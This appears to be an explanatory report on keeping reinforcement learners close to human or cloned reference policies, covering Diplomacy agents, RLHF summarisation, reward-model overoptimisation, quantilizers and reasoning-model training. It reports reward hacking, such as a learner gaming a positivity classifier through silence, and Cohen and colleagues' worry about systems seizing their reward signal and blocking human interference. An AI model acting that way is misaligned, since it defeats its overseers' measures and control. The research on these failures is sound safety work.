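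On most turns, the search used by the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus draws every player's λ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but Diplodocus then plays its own move at λ = 0.0001. It therefore models the other players as human-like while following a nearly unrestricted policy itself. On the first turn it plays at higher values, so that its openings are more varied and closer to human ones.

Bakhtin and colleagues also used this search during self-play training, with the same human clone as the reference throughout. The network that predicts final scores therefore learned from games between strong, fairly human-like players. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with values of 0.0001 and 0.1.

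They compared both with agents that used human games in other ways. In one set of tests, the agents played among a varied population of programs. In the other, each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The table gives average shares of the score in per cent, with one standard error for the games against people.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | With other programs | With people |
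|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13 | 13 ± 3 |
| DNVI | Starting policy and score predictions | 15 | – |
| BRBot | Clones as the six opponents | 18 | 23 ± 4 |
| DNVI-NPU | As DNVI, but the clone keeps suggesting the moves | 20 | – |
| Diplodocus-Low | Constant KL penalty | 29 | 26 ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | Constant KL penalty | 28 | 27 ± 4 |

In games with other programs, a human starting policy added only 2 points to the score from reward-only training, while the agents with a constant penalty scored more than twice as much as DORA. The agents also searched differently during play, so training doesn't account for all of this difference. In a separate comparison where every agent used the same search, DORA and DNVI became worse at predicting human moves as training continued, while Diplodocus-High improved its score a great deal and its predictions stayed accurate.

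DORA's results are the clearest evidence that self-play is not enough for playing seven-player Diplomacy with people. An earlier version had reached superhuman performance in two-player Diplomacy without any human data, but in the seven-player game with people, DORA scored about as well as an average player.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Among the 43 people and agents that played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. Since the shares in a game add up to 100 per cent, the six people in Diplodocus-High's games averaged about 12 per cent each, less than half of its 27 per cent. Diplodocus was therefore much better than the average participant, though the participants were not necessarily the people whose games it was trained on.

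Bakhtin and colleagues don't conclude that Diplodocus beats the best players, because the best human averaged 25 per cent over only 13 games, with a standard error of 6. The human games also don't show a clear difference between Diplodocus and BRBot, which learned to exploit clones and wasn't penalised for playing differently from them. Much of the benefit of human records in this tournament may therefore have come from practising against human-like opponents. The games with other programs clearly favour Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that clones blunder more often than people, so an agent that trains only against clones learns to expect mistakes that good players won't make.

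Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which plays the full game, including private negotiations in English. It used a language model to write messages and a form of piKL to plan moves, taking account of what everyone had said when predicting the other players' moves. Meta reported that in 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

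### Building human-like behaviour into the actions

A penalty still lets the learner behave unnaturally if the reward is high enough. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried restricting the actions themselves. They cut human demonstrations into short sequences of actions and trained a network to represent them with a limited set of codes. The learner uses reinforcement learning to learn which code to choose and when, and the network turns each code into a sequence of movements that suits the current situation. The learner can combine human-like sequences in new ways, but it can't easily make the shaking or spinning movements common in reward-trained agents.

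Guo and colleagues tested this on four simulated robot-hand tasks like those used for DAPG. They added their method to three reinforcement learning algorithms and report higher success rates and movements closer to the human recordings. They also asked people to tell the agents from human demonstrators, and the participants easily recognised the ordinary reward-trained agents but struggled with the restricted ones.

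Having people judge the whole behaviour tests human-likeness more directly than predicting the next move does. But the method has no equivalent of λ that developers can change after training. If the demonstrations don't contain a useful kind of movement, the learner may be unable to produce it, however large the reward.

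## Writing summaries with a learned reward

The rules of Go and StarCraft II determine who wins, so the reward is exact, but no such rule determines whether a summary is good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model using a reward learned from people's judgements. Developers now widely use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

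The demonstrators were Reddit users, who often add a short summary to a long post. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI kept about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, then trained the learner in three steps.

1. A language model learned to predict the users' summaries. This clone became both the starting policy and the reference policy.
2. Hired labellers read pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices from about 65,000 comparisons.
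3. The clone trained with PPO to raise the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

The reward model gives each summary a score r, fitted so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A summary that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73 per cent of the time. In these units, 0.05 is a weak penalty. At the exact optimum, an extra point makes a summary exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million, times more likely relative to another. Making each token in a 48-token summary about 1.5 times more likely is enough to produce that increase.

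Stiennon and colleagues also gave the critic its own network and initialized it from the reward model. This avoided starting with an untrained critic, which had ruined the block-stacking arm's cloned policy.

### How often people preferred the learner's summaries

The main test was how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred the summaries of a learner with 1.3 billion parameters 61 per cent of the time, and those of a clone ten times larger 43 per cent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a learner with 6.7 billion parameters about 70 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent after a correction for their greater length. Labellers gave 45 per cent of its summaries full marks for overall quality, compared with 23 per cent of the users' summaries.

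The learner therefore beat its demonstrators on a stated measure, but they weren't trying to do well on it. Labellers judged how well a summary served someone who could not see the post, while the users wrote for readers who could. One reviewer on NeurIPS's page for *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) described such reference summaries as usually noisy. On a separate set of news articles, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. Copying sentences worked badly on Reddit posts, so the learner's win there means more, but it doesn't show that the learner could beat a careful writer who followed the labellers' instructions.

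Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to have labellers spend as much time writing good summaries for a clone to imitate as they spent comparing summaries. Some of the gain may therefore come from better human data rather than from the reward. They also did not train a learner on the reward without cloning first, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the demonstrations helped.

### What happened as the penalty weakened

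To see how far they could trust the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several learners against an earlier version of it, each with a different penalty weight. As the penalty weakened, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model predicted that they would keep liking them more. The summaries produced with the weakest penalties still gave the gist of the post but were long, poor and full of quirks.

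The reward model's mistakes help explain this overoptimisation. When people edited summaries to make them better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version about 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only about 65 per cent of the time. The smaller reward model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end, even for posts from a forum where users tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Such mistakes matter little when the features that cause them are rare in summaries, but a learner rewarded for those features can make them common.

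The soufflé example shows how a learned reward differs from a game score. Suppose tasters rate the cook's soufflés, and a model learns to predict their ratings from photographs. The cook's taller soufflés were better, so the model learns to reward height. A learner without a penalty might then bake a very tall shell of dry egg white, which gets a higher score than anything the tasters ate. A penalty for departing from the cook keeps the learner close to the kind of soufflé whose ratings the model can predict reliably.

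In StarCraft II, the penalty only had to preserve useful behaviour, because a win counts however strangely the program plays. In RLHF, it also helps keep the reward model's scores accurate. Stiennon and colleagues give both reasons for their penalty, which keeps the learner's outputs varied and stops them becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on.

There is some direct evidence that the reward model became less reliable as the learner moved away from the clone. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 70 per cent of pairs of summaries written by the clone but only 62 per cent of pairs written by the trained learner. But the labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71 to 60 per cent, so the second set of pairs may simply have been harder to judge.

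### Gold reward and the square root of KL

Measuring true preference at many points during training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a learner cloned from human-written answers on a proxy's score and tracked the learner's gold score during training.

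They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, in which the clone writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the clone. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, and these formulas fitted the gain over the clone:

PPO: d × (a − b log d)

best-of-n: d × (a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method, but each curve keeps the same shape relative to its peak whatever their values. The formulas therefore show how much is lost by stopping too early or too late.

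| KL relative to its value at the peak | PPO, share of the peak gain | Best-of-n, share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Same | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | Far below the clone |

Stopping PPO at a quarter of the best KL loses 15 per cent of the possible gain, while going to four times the best KL loses 39 per cent. Developers who don't know where the peak is are therefore safer staying too close to the clone than moving too far from it. However, the formula for PPO breaks down very near the clone, where it gives an infinite slope.

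Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. A larger learner gained less, because it started from a better clone, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe KL for one method may be far from the best KL for another.

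Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty only made the learner settle closer to the clone, so it affected true quality much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slows the learner's departure from the clone even without a KL penalty.

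The peak shows that closeness to the demonstrator still matters a great deal, but in this experiment it made no difference whether a penalty or an early stop kept the learner close. In StarCraft II, where the reward was exact, the penalty helped instead by preserving strategies that the learner would need later. Developers need some measure of true quality to choose either the penalty weight or the stopping point.

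Replacing people with a gold model also leaves out cases where people's choices differ from what they want. The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the learner directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The PPO formula fitted those results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d.

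### Errors with heavy tails

A limit on KL might still fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the measured reward as true quality plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if, among the clone's outputs, the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Their proof uses a learner that almost always acts like the clone but, with probability c/t, produces an output with an error above t. Each such output adds at least t to the score, so the average rises by about c or more, however large t is. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the clone's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light tail, where that probability is exp(−t).

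| Error threshold t | How often the learner exceeds it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the learner can gain 10 points of measured reward with almost no KL. In the last row, 999 times in 1,000 it does what the clone would do, so its true quality has barely changed. With the light tail, no policy could raise the average error by 10 points with a KL of less than about 7.6 nats. The exact solution from the beginning of the report also fails when the measured reward has a heavy tail, because the total Z is infinite and the penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any β.

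Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, but its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. They could not search every sequence, so more extreme errors may exist.

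Even with a heavy tail, a learner may never find the outputs in the tail. In the example, the clone exceeds 10,000 only once in a trillion attempts. Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the tail. This is harder when the true reward also has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where an agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

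Heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Because the errors are independent of quality, exp(reward/β) splits into one factor for quality and another for error, and the quality factor still favours better outputs. Since gold scores did fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were related to quality. This could happen if, for example, the reward favours length and very long answers are worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

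### A chi-squared penalty

Two groups, led by Laidlaw and by Huang, argued in 2024 that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence can control reward errors better than KL. This divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × π(y)/π₀(y) − 1

Chi-squared averages the ratio π/π₀, while KL averages its logarithm, so chi-squared penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.02 down the table, but chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to about a million.

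The case for chi-squared rests on a short inequality (an instance of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality):

increase in the average error ≤ σ × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error on the clone's outputs. If σ is 0.5 and χ² is 1, the average error can rise by at most 0.5. A learner whose measured reward has risen by 2 points must then have improved by at least 1.5. The bound holds even if the errors are heavy-tailed or depend on quality, as long as σ is finite. An extremely heavy tail can make σ infinite, and the penalty could then fail. The inequality requires measuring errors only on the clone's outputs, which are the easiest to check.

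The chi-squared penalty treats rare discoveries like rare errors. In the soufflé example, raising the rare method's probability from one in a million to 0.99 gives a KL divergence of 13.6 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 980,000. A chi-squared penalty strong enough to prevent extreme errors could also stop the learner from adopting a much better recipe.

Laidlaw's group also proposed comparing how often two policies reach each situation, because policies that take similar actions can end up in very different situations. Kwa and colleagues respond that this alone does not solve the heavy-tail problem if the comparison still uses KL.

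### How much movement the data can support

A KL penalty towards the cloned model remains the usual choice, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a typical part of RLHF. Recent work has mainly studied how far the learner should move from the reference model and which model to use as the reference.

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the learner may move K nats and the reward model has M comparisons, then

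gain in true quality ≤ s × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit explains the square root in the earlier curves, since a gain of two standard deviations needs at least 2 nats and a gain of four needs at least 8. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and this model assumes that nothing is known about the quality of any others. Even a perfect judge could only choose the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average.

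Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, the recommended budget rises by only about 2.3 nats. If every answer is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit on the gain by about 40 per cent.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised by best-of-n and by directly reweighting the clone's answers. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. PPO uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n, so developers can't simply take log(pM) as a limit for PPO.

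The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than how far it moves the learner. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new algorithm with PPO on the Reddit summaries and found almost the same reward at each KL. But that reward was the reward model's score, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have liked the summaries equally.

Updating the reference during training can help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters to summarise text, and periodically reset the reference to the current learner. This worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a matching schedule, although the resets and the schedule have the same optimum in theory. The paper attributes this to the resets keeping the learner near a region where the reward model has already worked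 well, which a weaker penalty towards the original clone does not do.

Resetting the reference doesn't prevent every failure. *ARMOR* (2026) used the best model so far as the reference and studied training from the point where overoptimisation began. The learner could still collapse onto a few shortcuts with little increase in KL, because the reference already used them sometimes. Raising the penalty weight to 1 penalised all departures from the reference, including useful ones.

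*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from an inaccurate reward but doesn't make the reward more accurate. The paper recommends correcting the reward first, and notes that some developers have trained reasoning models with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty.

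## When the reference is only a model of the trusted person

Developers can't compute a trusted person's exact probability for every action, so a KL penalty has to use a model that imitates the person. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution can defeat the purpose of the penalty, even when the imitator was trained on a huge amount of data. They support this with a proof for an idealised imitator and an experiment with a language model.

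### Two small distances and an infinite one

Training an imitator makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(learner ‖ imitator) small. The designers want KL(learner ‖ person) to be small, but the other two don't guarantee this because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, that rule means two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. An example with two outcomes is enough to prove that KL divergence breaks the rule.

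Suppose a cook never leaves the kitchen with the gas on. Because the clone was trained on too few recordings, it assigns a probability of 1 in 200 to leaving with the gas on. The learner acts exactly like the clone.

- KL(cook ‖ clone) is log(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats.
- KL(learner ‖ clone) is zero.
- KL(learner ‖ cook) is infinite, because the learner sometimes does something that the cook never does.

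A better clone might reduce the probability to 1 in 20,000, but the last divergence would still be infinite.

Reward can make the problem much worse. If leaving the gas on raises the measured reward, a learner allowed to diverge from the clone by up to 1 nat could do it about 30 per cent of the time, and a learner allowed 5.3 nats could do it every time.

### Why new situations are cheap to exploit

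The main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could predict the demonstrator's actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The imitator increases the weight of programs that predict well, and it predicts by taking the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method, Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed exactly, but theorists use it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

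Now suppose something happens for the first time, such as a power cut in the kitchen. The proof goes as follows.

1. For any program that predicts the cook, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until the first power cut. After that, it predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. It needs them to describe the power cut, the reward and a search for high-scoring actions. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first program.
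3. The two programs agree about everything before the power cut, so no recording of the cook can change their relative weight.
4. The same is true of every program the imitator considers. When the power goes out, at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight is therefore on programs that now predict reward-seeking.
5. The imitator must then give any sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is at most Δ × log 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The printed theorem divides by log 2, which gives a looser limit.)

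This limit covers everything the learner does after the power cut, however long it continues. The first reward-seeking actions are unlikely under the imitator, but they are evidence for the programs that predicted them. The imitator soon gives further reward-seeking a high probability, so it adds little to the learner's penalty.

Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of Δ as small but don't give a figure. If Δ were 20 bits, the whole change would take about 14 nats. At 1,000 bits, it would take 693 nats, which is a lot for a short conversation but less than a thousandth of a nat per action over a million actions.

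The learner also doesn't need to cause the event. It can act like the imitator, with no KL penalty, until something unprecedented happens, then use its whole KL budget. Cohen and colleagues are mainly worried about very capable systems that could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. The theorem shows that a KL penalty towards this kind of imitator would be a weak obstacle to such behavior, even if the people being imitated would never behave that way. It doesn't show that a system would do this.

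The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the limit. More data helps only because simple events have already happened, so the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is always a new event, and some enormous values of T, such as large powers of ten, have very short descriptions. But the learner might have to wait an extremely long time for such a step, so this result matters less for a system that runs only briefly. Their practical example is self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

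Data helps more when the number of possible situations is limited. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that in such tasks the KL divergence between expert and clone shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. Even then, if the clone gives a forbidden action a probability of 1/N, a learner can choose that action with certainty while its KL divergence from the clone is log N nats. A thousand times more demonstrations would add only about 7 nats to that divergence.

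### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real language model by simulating a conversation between a teacher and a student. The learner wrote the teacher's messages. Mixtral, an open model, wrote the student's replies and was also the reference policy. After each reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the learner's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

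They first tried a constant penalty per nat but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the learner found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the learner from improving at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, set at 10 or 20 nats. At each token, the network determined how much of the remaining budget to use, then mixed its own probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount.

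With a budget of 20 nats, the learner learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty exchanges use very few tokens, so the learner could collect many of these 0.5 scores, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. With 10 nats, it couldn't keep the whole conversation silent, but it used almost all its budget to move towards silence.

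Most of the penalty came in the first few messages. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more of them, much as the imitator in the theorem comes to predict reward-seeking.

Ten nats is enough to make a learner always do something that its reference does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the learner was further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral. The guess is plausible, but they had no way to test it.

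They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which it chose the version named first.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat learner | 84.7 | 71.0 |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat learner | 88.7 | 96.0 |
| 10-nat learner against the 20-nat learner | 82.3 | 85.7 |

By this measure, the learner ended up clearly worse than its reference. That isn't surprising, since the positivity of a simulated student's replies is a poor measure of teaching. More importantly, a budget of only 10 nats didn't prevent it. The evidence is limited, because the only judge was a language model and each budget had only three runs. Cohen and colleagues dropped a fourth run at 10 nats because its learner earned much less reward. They also didn't compare the learner with human teachers or with a learner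 trained without a KL limit.

### Why total KL matters more than KL per token

A learner can behave differently from Mixtral even when its average divergence per token is small. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is an average of only 0.08 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues then retrained the learners on longer conversations with the same total budget, which lowered the average further. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because the learner uses nats to change its behaviour only once, and a longer conversation leaves more time after the change.

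A low average per token can therefore add up to a large departure over a whole answer. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token answer can diverge from the reference by 5 nats in total, which is enough for the learner to always do something that the reference does once in 150 attempts. A 10,000-token answer can diverge by 500 nats, which hardly restricts the learner.

With an ordinary penalty weight, the penalty does grow with the total divergence from the reference, but reward can also build up over a long task. At β = 0.5, a change that adds 20 nats of divergence lowers the objective by 10 points, which twenty extra half-point rewards are enough to offset.

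### Total variation and quantilizers

Some other measures of departure from the reference are worse than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise the measured reward. With a limit of 0.01, the learner can move 1 per cent of its probability to the highest-scoring behaviour available, even if the reference is the trusted person and that person would never do it. A finite KL divergence at least rules out behaviour to which the reference gives zero probability. This advantage largely disappears when the reference is an open-minded imitator, because it gives almost nothing zero probability.

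Quantilizers limit each action separately. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. A quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, ranks the actions by expected reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the best tenth, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was. If D(a) is the trusted distribution, Q(a) the quantilizer's and c(a) any cost that is never negative, then

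Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) · c(a)

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designers don't know what the cost is.

A KL limit allows much larger increases in the probability of rare actions than a quantilizer does. A 0.1-quantilizer is about 2.3 nats from the trusted distribution. A learner with a KL limit of 2.3 nats could take a one-in-a-million action about 20 per cent of the time, while the quantilizer could take it at most once in 100,000 times. A quantilizer also works better when an imitator replaces the trusted person, because it can multiply the probability of the imitator's mistakes by at most 1/q.

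*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that no other strategy guarantees a better result than quantilization if designers know only that the hidden harm from the demonstrator's actions is limited on average, and the reward never underestimates an action's true value by more than some fixed amount. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this guarantee matters more than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which RLHF already uses.

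The guarantee fails if there is no limit on how far the reward can underestimate an action. The demonstrator may take some actions with huge hidden harms and others with huge hidden benefits that make up for them. A quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. Carey also points out that methods that add imitation and reward together, such as DQfD and the Q-filter, are not designed for reward errors and can lead to arbitrarily large losses.

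Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and reward-only training taught it to lean until it fell over. Carey trained the quantilizers by cloning only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the misleading reward. On the true score, they beat reward-only training in all three tasks. They clearly beat a clone of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

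Quantilizers also work poorly when they make many choices in a row. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each of ten steps separately, some sequences can become ten billion times as likely as under the reference. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to whole policies in tasks with a finite number of states, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the task.

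### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty and changing the imitator. Their preferred design is a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a list of plausible models of the demonstrator. A model stays on the list if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all other models at least as likely. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to it.

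Suppose one model predicts that the cook will open the oven with probability 0.7 and keep it shut with probability 0.3. Another predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The pessimistic imitator opens the oven with probability 0.4 and keeps it shut with probability 0.3. With the remaining 0.3, it asks the cook what to do.

If the true model of the cook is on the list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the cook does. Therefore

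KL(learner ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(learner ‖ cook)

and a limit on the first divergence also limits the second. If the cook never leaves the gas on, the learner can't do so at any finite KL. A program that predicts reward-seeking after a power cut no longer helps the learner, because adding a model to the list can only lower the imitator's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

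The true model stays on the list with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight, so α should be much smaller than w. But a smaller α lets more models onto the list, so the models disagree more and the learner asks for help more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed probability of asking, taken over all time steps, has a finite expected value, so requests become rarer but may never stop.

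One experiment tested the imitator, without a reward, in a simulated travel agency. An employee chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, and the imitator considered about half a million models of how she chose. It asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. The theorem guarantees far less. If all the models start with equal weight, its limit on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

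The guarantee also requires the imitator's list of models to include the true demonstrator, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Setting α requires an estimate of w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general method for making one. They also don't know a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the list, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

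They also acknowledge limits to their case against ordinary imitators. Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, and the experiment did not test their claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Silence was simple and earned a lot of reward, but its simplicity didn't come from being the best strategy. The experiment supports the rest of the argument, that a learner can, for a small penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would be unlikely to show.

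### How much better the learner could become

Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but not the best possible. In a forum discussion of their paper, one commenter objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another adds that a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that led to it. A third is less pessimistic, thinking that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too.

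*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a learner that maximises reward in familiar situations and defers to a trusted mentor in new ones. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the learner therefore expects that trying something new could raise its reward only slightly but might lower it a great deal. When its expected reward falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the learner can discover the mentors' strategies.

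Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this learner eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that its reward-seeking policy will never be the first to cause a given event, such as a particular disaster, if L is large enough. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. If the mentors are themselves simple programs, a large enough L also prevents the learner from taking any action that all of them would avoid.

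This learner, like Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Because it treats good and bad novelty alike, it may never achieve results that require more skill than its mentors have.

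## Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

A simple program can check whether the answer to a maths problem is 73 or whether code passes its tests, while a reward model can misjudge a summary. Developers call the program's check a verifiable reward and use it to train language models to reason at length before they answer. The demonstrator is the pretraining text, which people and other models wrote. Pretraining produces a base model that in effect imitates everyone who wrote the text. The writers have no score to compare against, so researchers compare the trained model with its base model.

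### How GRPO works

The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm computes the advantage of each answer i by comparing its reward with the others in the group:

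Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

4. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the advantage is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

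PPO estimates advantages with a critic. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so an untrained critic can't damage a good starting policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this also saves memory but usually requires many more answers per problem. In the original experiment, GRPO raised the score of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

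If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, all 16 answers in a group of 16 will be wrong 85 per cent of the time, and this rises to 98 per cent when it solves the problem one time in a thousand.

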